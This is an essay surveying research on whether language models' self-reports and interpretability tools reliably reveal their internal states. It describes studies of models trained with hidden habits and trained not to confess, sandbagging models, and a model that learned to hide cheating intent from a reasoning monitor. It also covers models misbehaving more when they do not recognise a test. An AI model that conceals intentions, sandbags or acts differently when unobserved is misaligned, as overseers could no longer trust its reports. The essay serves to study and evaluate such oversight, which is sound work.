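| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% | 12.8 points |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so ability can't explain why Llama was better at predicting Llama's behaviour. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour stopped getting more accurate after about 10,000 examples.

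Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself, yet the model's predictions of its own behaviour partly followed the change. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suspect that the models internally compute what they would write and then extract the property they were asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed when the reply was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. It also limits the practical value of the result, since anyone who wants to know how a model would continue a sentence can run the model.

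The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer, a question closer to a real explanation. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Without this comparison, Llama's score would have looked like self-knowledge.

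Later comparisons produced different results. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. Their observer was a different model with nearly identical knowledge. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

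The researchers who found Gemma's coding mistake studied the broadest range of behaviours. Their AI investigator looked for odd replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts and measured how often the odd behaviour recurred. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Each was trained on claims about itself and, separately, on claims about the other model. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training improved predictions considerably, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcript and had no special training.

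Explanations in ordinary prose did worse in the same study. After the models were trained on the investigator's explanations, their own explanations helped weak AI readers predict what an edit would do. But these explanations misled strong readers, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable. It gives a predictor model either a model's own explanation of an answer or one from a different family's model that gave the same answer. In every family tested, the model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, although success on one task did not simply carry over to others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which reviewed this literature in November 2026, concludes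 that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Predicting an answer is different from explaining what produced it. To test explanations, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 imaginary shoppers. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each shopper compared two options on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the one with the higher total

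ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + … + ω₅*o*₅,

where *o*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i* and ωᵢ is a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each shopper and never showed it the weights. They then estimated the weights it had learned from its new choices, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the learned ones, explaining 29% of the variance. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model on correct reports for half of the shoppers, and the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74, or 55% of the variance. The highest correlation they know of in people is about 0.80.

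The comparison model was the original GPT-4o, which had not seen the choices. Its reports correlated only 0.10 with the weights, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. But an equally informed observer would have had the 5,000 training choices and could have estimated the weights from them by regression, as the researchers did from the model's own choices. The experiment establishes that the reports were fairly accurate, but not how they compare with such an observer's estimates. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the model was introspecting. Training it to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences without inspecting its own decisions.

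Training on correct reports also improved reports of preferences that nobody had planted, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation for these rose from 0.46 to 0.71, which suggests that training on known states may improve reports of unknown ones. But comparison with an observer is even more necessary here, because another model might guess these preferences just as well.

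### Models trained to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained an observer on three kinds of question. The first was what sort of text makes a particular feature active. The second was how the model's output for a text such as "Paris is the capital of" would change if part of its internal activity came from a run on "Rome is the capital of" instead. The third was whether and how the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the hint at the end. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods or from rerunning the model.

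| Question | Target model | Target explaining itself | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a feature responds to (score out of 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Effect of replacing an activation (exact answers) | Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Effect of removing a hint (exact answers) | Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

A model's advantage in explaining its own features seems to come from the similarity between the explaining model's activations and the target's, and probably isn't self-knowledge in any interesting sense. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 when explaining Llama 3.1 8B, as good as the target's own score. A less similar model has to translate the activation before it can describe it. Fitting a translation in advance raised the score of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 63.9 to 74.1. Singh and colleagues similarly object that a model works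 in its own representational space by construction, so we should expect it to have some advantage over other models.

This objection doesn't apply to the hint question, because both models read the same words and neither received an activation. The 25-point margin is large and conflicts with the ties on similar questions two subsections earlier. This may be partly because Qwen could work out how it would answer a multiple-choice question without the hint. That answer is a single letter, whereas the odd behaviours in real conversations often developed over a long reply. This explanation fits Binder and colleagues' account of how models predict themselves, but it doesn't explain why Llama had no advantage in their own experiment with hints.

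Another way to test an explanation is to let the behaviour change and check whether the explanation changes too. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3 8B to explain whether removing a hint would change its answer, using labels that described its behaviour before the training. Training on explanations also alters how a model answers ordinary questions, so some of the labels became false along the way. The researchers limited this drift by minimising

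−log *p*(*e* | *q*) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers),

averaged over the training examples. The first term is small when the model gives the labelled explanation *e* to a question *q*, and KL measures how far its answers have moved from the original ones. The number λ sets how strongly the training resists that movement.

With λ = 1, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than the behaviour the labels described. Where the two required different explanations, the model gave the explanation that matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, compared with 63% on a task about refusing requests. With λ = 0, the model instead described its former behaviour better than its current behaviour.

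Guo and colleagues also copied activations between pairs of prompts in the model trained with λ = 1. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction (*r* = 0.89), so the two probably share some computation. The explanations therefore did much of what an instrument should do, since they followed changes in the model's state without recalibration. However, this result covers only the effect of one known part of the prompt, not anything else that might have shaped the answer.

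### How much an observer may do

Whether a model counts as introspecting depends on how the term is defined. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan require only that a self-report is accurate and that the state it describes helped cause it. Their example is a model's *temperature*, *T*, which controls how randomly it picks each token. The probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the score the last layer gives it, so raising *T* makes improbable tokens more common. They asked a Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low, and it could answer correctly.

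Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example about a real thermometer. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The patient reads it and correctly reports a fever. The fever helped cause the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore propose that introspection must give information about an internal state more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

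They repeated the temperature experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or crazy sentences at settings from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting. In a second experiment, the models judged the temperature no better than chance, and no better for their own sentences than for those of other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites this as an example of a self-report that relies on surface cues anyone can use.

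The result illustrates the definition well but is weak evidence about models in general. Temperature acts on the scores after the last layer, so it affects the activations only through the tokens already chosen. The network therefore has no internal state of being at a high temperature that it could have reported.

The limit on the observer's computation is essential. Singh and colleagues require that a label *y* depend on a model's activations *h* and not be recoverable from the text *t*, which they write as high mutual information *I*(*h*; *y*) and low *I*(*t*; *y*). No state that arises naturally could meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because the text determines the activations, and anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power can recover from the text whatever the activations contain. Privileged access to a natural state can therefore only mean that the model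 gets the information with less computation or more reliably than an observer with limited resources. The same limit, applied strictly, might disqualify Binder and colleagues' result, since running Llama on the original prompt takes about as much computation as asking it to predict its own behaviour, and gives the exact answer. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite that result as evidence of privileged access.

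Sometimes a very cheap observer is enough. In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models completed statements such as "The capital of France is" after reading evidence for a false answer, such as Rome. A score computed from the activations measured how strongly the model represented each answer. The models then had to predict whether new scores would be low, medium or high, after seeing labelled examples. Singh and colleagues gave simple classifiers nothing but the initial representations of the words "France" and "Rome":

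| Score to predict | Llama 3 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from 450 examples, while the models learned from 30. The comparison therefore shows that the labels are partly predictable from the input, but not that the models predicted them that way. Still, as with the similar experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, it removes the reason for thinking that the models have access to their activations.

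### Reports scored against planted habits

Researchers can score a model's reports about its habits more easily if they already know which habits it has. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits. The habits include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their habit from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it.

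Many of the models admitted the habit when asked, which made them poor stand-ins for a model that hides something, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess. An automated system searched for prompts that produced confessions, another model rewrote the replies without the admissions, and the researchers trained the models on the results. Confessions became much rarer, but the habits persisted. A denial from one of these models is therefore almost no evidence about its habits.

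An AI auditor then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. Giving it a version of the model steered towards honesty reduced this to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed up these false leads.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to make better confessions:

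1. They made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks.
2. They trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that can be added to any of the copies. The same adapter had to make every copy describe its own habit when asked a general question about its behaviour.
3. They refined the adapter by training it to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.
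4. They added it to models with habits that it had not been trained to describe.

With the adapter, the AuditBench auditor succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside a conversation format. The adapter's lead over other ways of questioning a model from outside may therefore be very small.

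The adapter clearly increased how much models disclosed. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on an open copy of the model with the hidden objective, the one trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. Its answers revealed 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but they never included the objective that connected them.

False reports are the adapter's main weakness. With the adapter, the original Llama model often reported habits that appear in the adapter's training set but that Llama doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues call the false-positive rate high, and they measured it most directly for *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). They used two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag for an earlier study, in which ten detection methods had failed. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' replies reported some kind of sandbagging, compared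 with 15.8% of replies from AuditBench models, which don't sandbag.

If 1 model in 100 sandbagged, one such claim would raise the probability only from 1% to 2.1%. An auditor could collect many replies from the same model, but this helps only if sandbagging caused the difference. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may share some incidental feature with the sandbaggers used to train the adapter. They also had no harmless version of Llama as a control. The details of the claims were mostly wrong. The models typically said they needed a password to answer certain questions correctly, a pattern from the adapter's training set. These reports may have correctly indicated that something was there but misidentified it, like Qwen's reports of injected thoughts about apples.

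### Habits that nobody planted

Planted habits are probably easier to report than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model, whereas a habit that emerges during ordinary training may be spread more widely. A planted habit is also a recent change to a known original model, and an adapter might learn to describe that change without being able to describe the model's behaviour in general.

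Shenoy and colleagues tested this by planting a habit before they built the adapter, so that every copy used in its training already had the habit. They did not train the adapter to report it. The models described habits planted this way in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 22% and 26% when the same habits were planted afterwards. Without an adapter the rates were zero, so the adapter still helped the models report older habits, but its effect fell by more than half.

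*Would this change your answer?* suggests a further difference. A planted habit often shows up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned, but when Gemma misread the randomNum function, the cause was already visible in the prompt. An observer needed to know that the names had caused the mistake, and tools that list or describe an activation's contents rarely show that link. Self-reports might show it, but models have only matched observers on such behaviours, so there is little reason to expect that they will.

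This matters less to someone checking a customer's retrained copy of a known model, because they are looking for a recent difference. Shenoy and colleagues simulated such a case with nine copies trained to comply with harmful requests in code. They had another model summarise the adapter's reports as five guesses, and one of the guesses was right in 57.8% of attempts. The AuditBench results are much weaker evidence for a developer who wants to know what a model learned in its original training.

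### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers often take it as a report of what shaped the answer. This reasoning has an advantage over an explanation requested afterwards, because the model reads it as it goes along and it can help to produce the answer. But other influences may be missing from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which models followed hints that researchers had planted in the prompt, but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A mention of a hint may therefore be informative, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the hint had no influence, just as a model's denial of an injected thought is weak evidence that none was injected.

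Hints are causes that experimenters plant, and tests that use them may overstate how well attempts to improve the reasoning work. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in experiments with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. The paper's own investigator also found that reasoning models showed many natural behaviours whose causes were hard to predict, even with the reasoning in view.

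Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Plunkett and colleagues note a widespread view that training frontier models directly on their written reasoning is unsafe because it could encourage deception. They cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on its tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so counting only its open admissions would have overestimated the improvement.

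A model penalised for reporting a state may learn to stop reporting it, whether or not the state is still there. AuditBench deliberately trained models not to confess to their habits, which changed what the models reported but left the habits in place.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model on its reports, and in their case the reports came to match the model's behaviour more closely. The difference is probably in what the training rewarded. Their labels favoured explanations that were accurate, or had been when the training began, including admissions that a hint had changed the answer. A penalty on admissions discourages them whether or not the model has something to admit, and the model can avoid the penalty by changing either its behaviour or its report. If a model's reasoning was a reliable guide before training with such a penalty, that is therefore a poor reason to trust it afterwards.

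## What the cases share, and whether reliability is enough

For each of six kinds of reading, the table below gives the target state, the ground truth researchers had, and the control that most changed or clarified the result.

| Reading | Target state | Ground truth | Most revealing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Whether an answer is correct | Answer keys | Keeping the question and changing the answer |
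| Deception detectors | Whether a model is lying | Instructions to lie, trained habits, contradictions | Testing on a different kind of lie |
| Written descriptions of activations | What an activation represents | The text, and facts or habits planted in training | Starting the describing model on false summaries |
| Signs of test suspicion | Whether a model suspects a test | None, but researchers can make suspicion more or less likely | Putting ordinary requests into exam format |
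| Reports of inserted concepts | The concept added to the activations | The researchers' record of what they added | Asking unrelated questions during the insertion |
| Explanations of behaviour | What caused a reply | Reruns with an edited prompt, planted habits | Giving an outside observer the same evidence |

Most of these controls showed that something closely related to the target state could produce the same readings, such as an easy question, an instruction to lie or the layout of an exam. Readings were usually most reliable on cases like those researchers had used to develop the methods, and readings in words tended to be more reliable about the general content of a state than about its details. Ground truth is also scarcer for states inside the model than for facts about the world, so the readings people most want, those of states that nobody deliberately put there, have the weakest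 track records.

### The case for reading outputs as instruments

None of these controls required anyone to decide whether a model has beliefs or feelings. For example, researchers can check a model's stated confidence against an answer key even if philosophers never agree on whether a model can be unsure of something.

The instrument view also applies the same standard to tools and self-reports. In the study of 3,020 forecasts, a probe of the model's activations ranked the forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence did. This suggests that a measurement of a model's internals isn't necessarily better evidence than the model's statements.

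Testing reliability also makes failures measurable. When researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, its false reports of injected thoughts rose from 0% to 7.3%, and they could weigh that increase against the extra detections. A measured error rate is easier to act on than a vague suspicion that a model's reports are insincere. Some interpretability researchers have reorganised their work along similar lines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress by empirical feedback.

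An instrument doesn't have to be perfect to justify a belief. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) starts from two conditions from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary reason to assume that it is, such as a run of good results or other people's word. Critics object that no clock is perfectly accurate, so no clock would count as reliable. Iizuka replies that someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about 1:55.

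Users can interpret a model's words in the same way. Someone who knows how overconfident the forecasting model was can read "93%" and believe the probability is about 70%. Iizuka calls this regarding the output as an instrument, whereas people usually take testimony at face value. On this account, the same sentence can serve as an instrument reading or as testimony, depending on how the reader uses it.

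### States that vary together

A reading that has reliably correlated with one concept may still be tracking another. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an online guide to the field, gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God". On closer inspection, the feature might turn out to be active on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or even on unrelated text. If every religious text in the original test had mentioned God, the test could not have shown whether the feature meant "God" or "religion".

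Suppose that a reading follows a neighbouring state *N* exactly, while its users think that it follows the target state *S*. Its accuracy about *S* is then

P(reading correct about *S*) = P(*S* and *N* agree).

The reading will look 98% accurate if the two states agree in 98% of the test cases. The same reading will do no better than a coin toss if people later use it on cases where the states agree only half the time.

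Chalmers (2025) discusses two versions of this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature that was active when a model was being sycophantic. But a model can flatter someone without representing flattery, so the feature might mark a habit, a concept or a goal. A more serious ambiguity is in the model's attitude to what it represents. A system might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it aims to cause one. A reading that tracked only the concept of an earthquake would be the same in both cases, though the second system is far more dangerous.

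Researchers can sometimes separate the candidates by intervening. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello. Probes could read the positions of the black and white pieces from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations so that a black piece on square e4 registered as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. The network therefore used the activations as its record of the board, so they did more than correlate with it.

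When nobody can separate the states, the user of an instrument can make a weaker claim about what it detects. An alarm described as responding to prompts that look like tests is still useful. Similarly, the height of the column in a thermometer depends on the temperature of the mercury, but people use it to learn the temperature of the room. They can ignore the difference until sunlight falls on the glass and warms the mercury. So this objection does little harm while the neighbouring states occur together, but the instrument can mislead its users if the states separate and nobody notices.

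### Who answers for a reading

Another objection is that giving someone a reason to believe something is an act, and that only agents who can be held responsible for their acts can perform it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) develop this objection in *The Testimony Gap*, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. Brandom holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment to defend it and act on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it, because the child isn't about to flee. Sparrow and Flenady hold that machines can't be responsible for what they do, since nothing would count as a machine feeling remorse or being punished. They conclude that machines can't assert anything and that their outputs alone give no reason for belief.

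Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. According to him, the bird functions at most as a measuring instrument. Because its squawks are reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby. But a person who reports that something is red is also committed to its being coloured and not green, and others can use the statement as a premise and hold the speaker to it. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks.

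This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat a chatbot as a witness, but it is largely consistent with the instrument view. Sparrow and Flenady allow that someone who has watched a machine perform reliably over time can vouch for it, even without a complete explanation of how it works. They add that a person must take responsibility for the record. "The machine said so" may excuse someone who passed on a falsehood, but it doesn't justify the claim. If a laboratory releases a model partly because a lie detector raised no alarm, the laboratory is vouching for the detector. It can do this fairly well for instructed lies, where it knows the right answers, but much less well for uninstructed ones.

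They also point out that a reliable reading may not be enough to justify acting on it. A police force that arrests members of an over-policed minority based on a machine's predictions has to justify more than the machine's accuracy. That is a good reason to hold decisions to a further standard, but it doesn't make the reading worse evidence.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, because most theories of meaning require intentions, conventions or causal links that chatbots lack. To explain how people can still learn facts from a chatbot, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, the paper proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which a character is speaking to them. Some make-believe helps people learn about real things. For example, people can learn where the town of Crotone is from the description that it lies on the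 arch of the Italian boot.

Mallory applies this to ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory finds it more plausible that the secretary was playing along and wanted privacy. She had watched Weizenbaum write the program, and a person who believed it was a new form of intelligent life would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

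People use a pocket calculator in much the same way, treating the marks on its screen as answers to their questions. They learn arithmetic facts from it because the marks reliably match the correct answers. People can also treat a Ouija board's messages as answers, but they gain no knowledge from them, presumably because nothing ties the messages to the facts. So on Mallory's account, an informative output must correspond reliably to the facts and have a user who knows how to read it, but it needs neither a speaker nor literal meaning.

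The account fits self-reports less well. When Siri's character names Ouagadougou, the word refers to the same city inside the game and outside it. When a chatbot's character says that it is happy, the statement is about the character, and Mallory insists that the character isn't the software. Siri, for example, has remained the same character while engineers replaced the programs underneath. Anyone who uses the statement as evidence about a model's activations must therefore show that the character's professed moods vary with the model's states. Make-believe can't establish this connection, though steering experiments can test for it.

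### Testimony on every subject but one

In practice, most people treat chatbots as what Craig calls informants, not as instruments. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, none of which they do with a thermometer. But when a chatbot writes that it finds a problem interesting, they tend to dismiss the statement without weighing it. Petruzella argues that people lack good grounds for treating such self-reports differently from a chatbot's other statements.

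That a model learned such phrases from human writing is the usual reason for dismissing its self-reports, but a weak one. The model also learned the date of the Battle of Hastings from human writing, and nobody dismisses the date for that reason. People also tend to accept a model's denial that it has feelings but explain away a claim to have them, although training could have produced either. Petruzella is clearly right about denials, which were almost worthless as evidence once researchers had trained the AuditBench models not to confess.

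The natural defence of the exemption is that people can check a date but not a feeling. Petruzella replies that human reports of pain have no outside check either, and that indirect checks on a model may be possible, such as whether its reports are consistent over time, fit its behaviour or correlate with structures that interpretability researchers find. Anyone who thinks such checks would be worthless should say what evidence would change their mind.

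A simple model of Iizuka's helps to show how far the defence works. Suppose a chatbot's statements are true with probability *a*, and the reader correctly recognises a statement as true or false with probability *b*, believing only those that seem true. Then

P(true | believed) = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60% of the statements are true (*a* = 0.6) and the reader judges correctly 90% of the time (*b* = 0.9), about 93% of what the reader believes is true. If the reader is only guessing (*b* = 0.5), that share falls to *a*, or 60%. Many people can notice something odd about a wrong date, but they have little or no ability to recognise a false report about a model's internal state. Readers therefore have reason to trust the same source more about history than about itself, even if it is equally accurate on both subjects.

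That justifies a difference in trust, but not ignoring the reports altogether. The difference applies equally to denials. The instrument view avoids the inconsistency by requiring a track record on every subject, and Petruzella accepts that treating outputs consistently as data would be coherent.

Petruzella also worries about a credibility trap, in which any training that shapes what a model says about its inner states gives people reason to suspect that the training produced the statements. This is true, but calibrating an instrument also shapes its readings. A thermometer maker marks the scale using melting ice and boiling water, and that is part of why people trust the thermometer. So the important question is whether the training rewarded agreement with the state. It did when researchers trained GPT-4o on correct reports about the imaginary shoppers, and the model's other reports also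 improved. For felt experience, though, nobody has a known reference point, like melting ice, to calibrate reports against.

### Two sources with the same record

The objections so far do little to reduce the value of a good record. A harder objection is that the record covers only cases someone could check. Suppose source A is right 95% of the time, whether or not anyone can check it. Source B is right 95% of the time when someone can check it and 50% of the time when nobody can. In 1,000 checked cases, each source will get about 950 right, so their records won't distinguish them.

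More checking doesn't help to tell them apart. If a source gets *k* of *n* checked cases right, the evidence changes the odds between A and B as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.95*ᵏ* · 0.05*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*) / (0.95*ᵏ* · 0.05*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*) = old odds.

Someone who initially thinks the source is equally likely to be A or B should expect it to be right in 72.5% of the cases that nobody can check, the average of 95% and 50%. A million successful checks should not change this estimate, because they only make the 95% figure more precise, and that figure describes cases where the user already has another way of knowing the answer.

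Source B doesn't have to be deceptive. A probe fitted to instructed lies can have B's profile, because researchers can check it on lies they ordered but usually can't check it on lies that arise unprompted. Its accuracy falls on unprompted lies because they differ from instructed ones, not because the probe detects whether anyone is checking. An NLA might have the same profile, since people can check its claims about the text but not most of its claims about the model's state.

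Hidden checks can expose a model that behaves differently when it is being checked. Suppose an inspector checks 20 cases that the source can't distinguish from unchecked ones. A would get at least 17 right about 98% of the time, and B about 0.1% of the time. Hidden checks don't help with the probe, because no inspector has the right answers for lies the model wasn't instructed to tell.

Safety tests provide real examples of track records that didn't extend to new conditions. These tests use a model's behaviour during testing as evidence of how it will behave in real use. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers partly suppressed its representation of being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a similar result from OpenAI and Apollo Research.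 Removing signs of test awareness from models' written reasoning increased their covert misbehaviour, and adding such signs reduced it.

Models can also behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, acting on a guess about what an evaluator wants) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the results were a fair guide to which model would behave better, though a poor guide to how often any of them would misbehave. OpenAI could discover this because it had some view of real use. The test scores alone did not indicate whether the models would behave better or worse there.

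Extending a record of reliability to new conditions therefore requires a theory of what produces the reading. Without one, a 95% record describes only past checks. People trust a thermometer in a locked room because they know why mercury expands, and that it does so whether or not anyone is comparing the thermometer with another. They also know that the thermometer's record will stop applying at mercury's freezing point.

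### Whether the theory must mention intentions

A theory about mechanisms is probably enough to justify trusting some readings that can't be checked. Researchers found that Gemma's stated confidence depends partly on an activation that forms before anyone asks for a rating. Gemma computes this activation whether or not anyone has an answer key, which gives some reason to expect the same process to operate on questions that nobody can mark. Those questions may also be harder, though, which would make Gemma's stated confidence less well calibrated.

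Training incentives can explain other failures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their training rewards an NLA for reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward it for faithful descriptions. That is enough to predict, without assuming anything about the NLA's motives, that false but informative claims might survive training, as they did in the NLA that began with false summaries.

But incentives don't determine what a model learns. Suppose training rewards a model for reports that graders can verify. The model might learn to report its states accurately, or whatever a grader would accept. If the graders are always right, both policies earn the same rewards and differ only in cases the graders can't verify. The training record therefore has the same weakness as the record of sources A and B.

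Considering a source's intentions becomes useful when the source can recognise that someone is checking it and adjust. A list of the conditions in which it has failed so far would be little help in predicting whether it will fail in new ones. Its intentions support a more general prediction, that it will misreport whenever it represents itself as unobserved and misreporting would serve one of its goals. This prediction uses what Chalmers calls the belief-desire-action principle, that a system with a goal tends to act in ways that would achieve the goal if its beliefs were true.

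Chalmers argues that interpretability research should aim to identify *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. Identifying concepts is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The long-term goal is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move.

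This doesn't require a theory of machine minds. Chalmers proposes *generalized* propositional attitudes, which a very simple system can have. A thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70, and we can predict that it will turn on the heating without settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers accepts that an account of the underlying algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than an account of its attitudes will. However, people may be unable to follow the algorithmic account, and it may miss generalisations that are obvious once we know the system's goal.

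A complete thought log would expose source B if it recorded a goal of being accurate only when someone is checking. But according to Chalmers, no current method comes close to producing such a log. Probes must be trained on known answers, and it is unclear how anyone would get these for a model's goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and written reasoning is often inaccurate or incomplete. An entry in a thought log would also be a reading, with its own checked and unchecked cases. Appealing to intentions therefore still requires validation, and it adds a target state that is harder to validate than most.

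A thought log also might not record facts at all. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, revives an argument from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. If having a belief or desire is just a matter of which interpretation makes best sense of a system, several incompatible interpretations may do equally well. The log's contents would then depend partly on its author's choices.

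Suppose a model refuses to answer a chemistry question. It might have the goal of preventing harm and represent the question as dangerous, or it might have the goal of pleasing a grader and represent itself as being graded. Both interpretations fit the refusal, but they predict different behaviour once the model no longer represents itself as being graded. Researchers can test this by suppressing that representation, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that the blackmail scenario was artificial.

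If two interpretations made the same predictions in every condition, including under every intervention, someone deciding how far to trust a reading would not need to choose between them. The argument from indeterminacy is therefore a bigger problem for the idea that a log reveals a model's true beliefs than for the log's practical use. According to the abstract, the argument also depends on a particular view of what attitudes are. Chalmers discusses other views, on which an attitude's content depends on the information a state carries and how the system uses it. These views may leave less room for choice between interpretations, though nobody has worked out a complete theory of this kind.

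The theory behind a reading needs to include whatever could make the source behave differently in unchecked cases. For a probe, that might be the kind of lie it was fitted to, and for an NLA, it might be the reward used in training. For a model that can recognise a test, it includes something that functions as a belief about being tested and something that functions as a goal. The instrument view can include such states if researchers define them by what they do, but it can no longer leave out the source's aims entirely.

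### What the tools are trusted with now

Laboratories already use some of these tools, although such theories are incomplete. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team why it has moved from seeking a full understanding of neural networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that problems may become harder to catch by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

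According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

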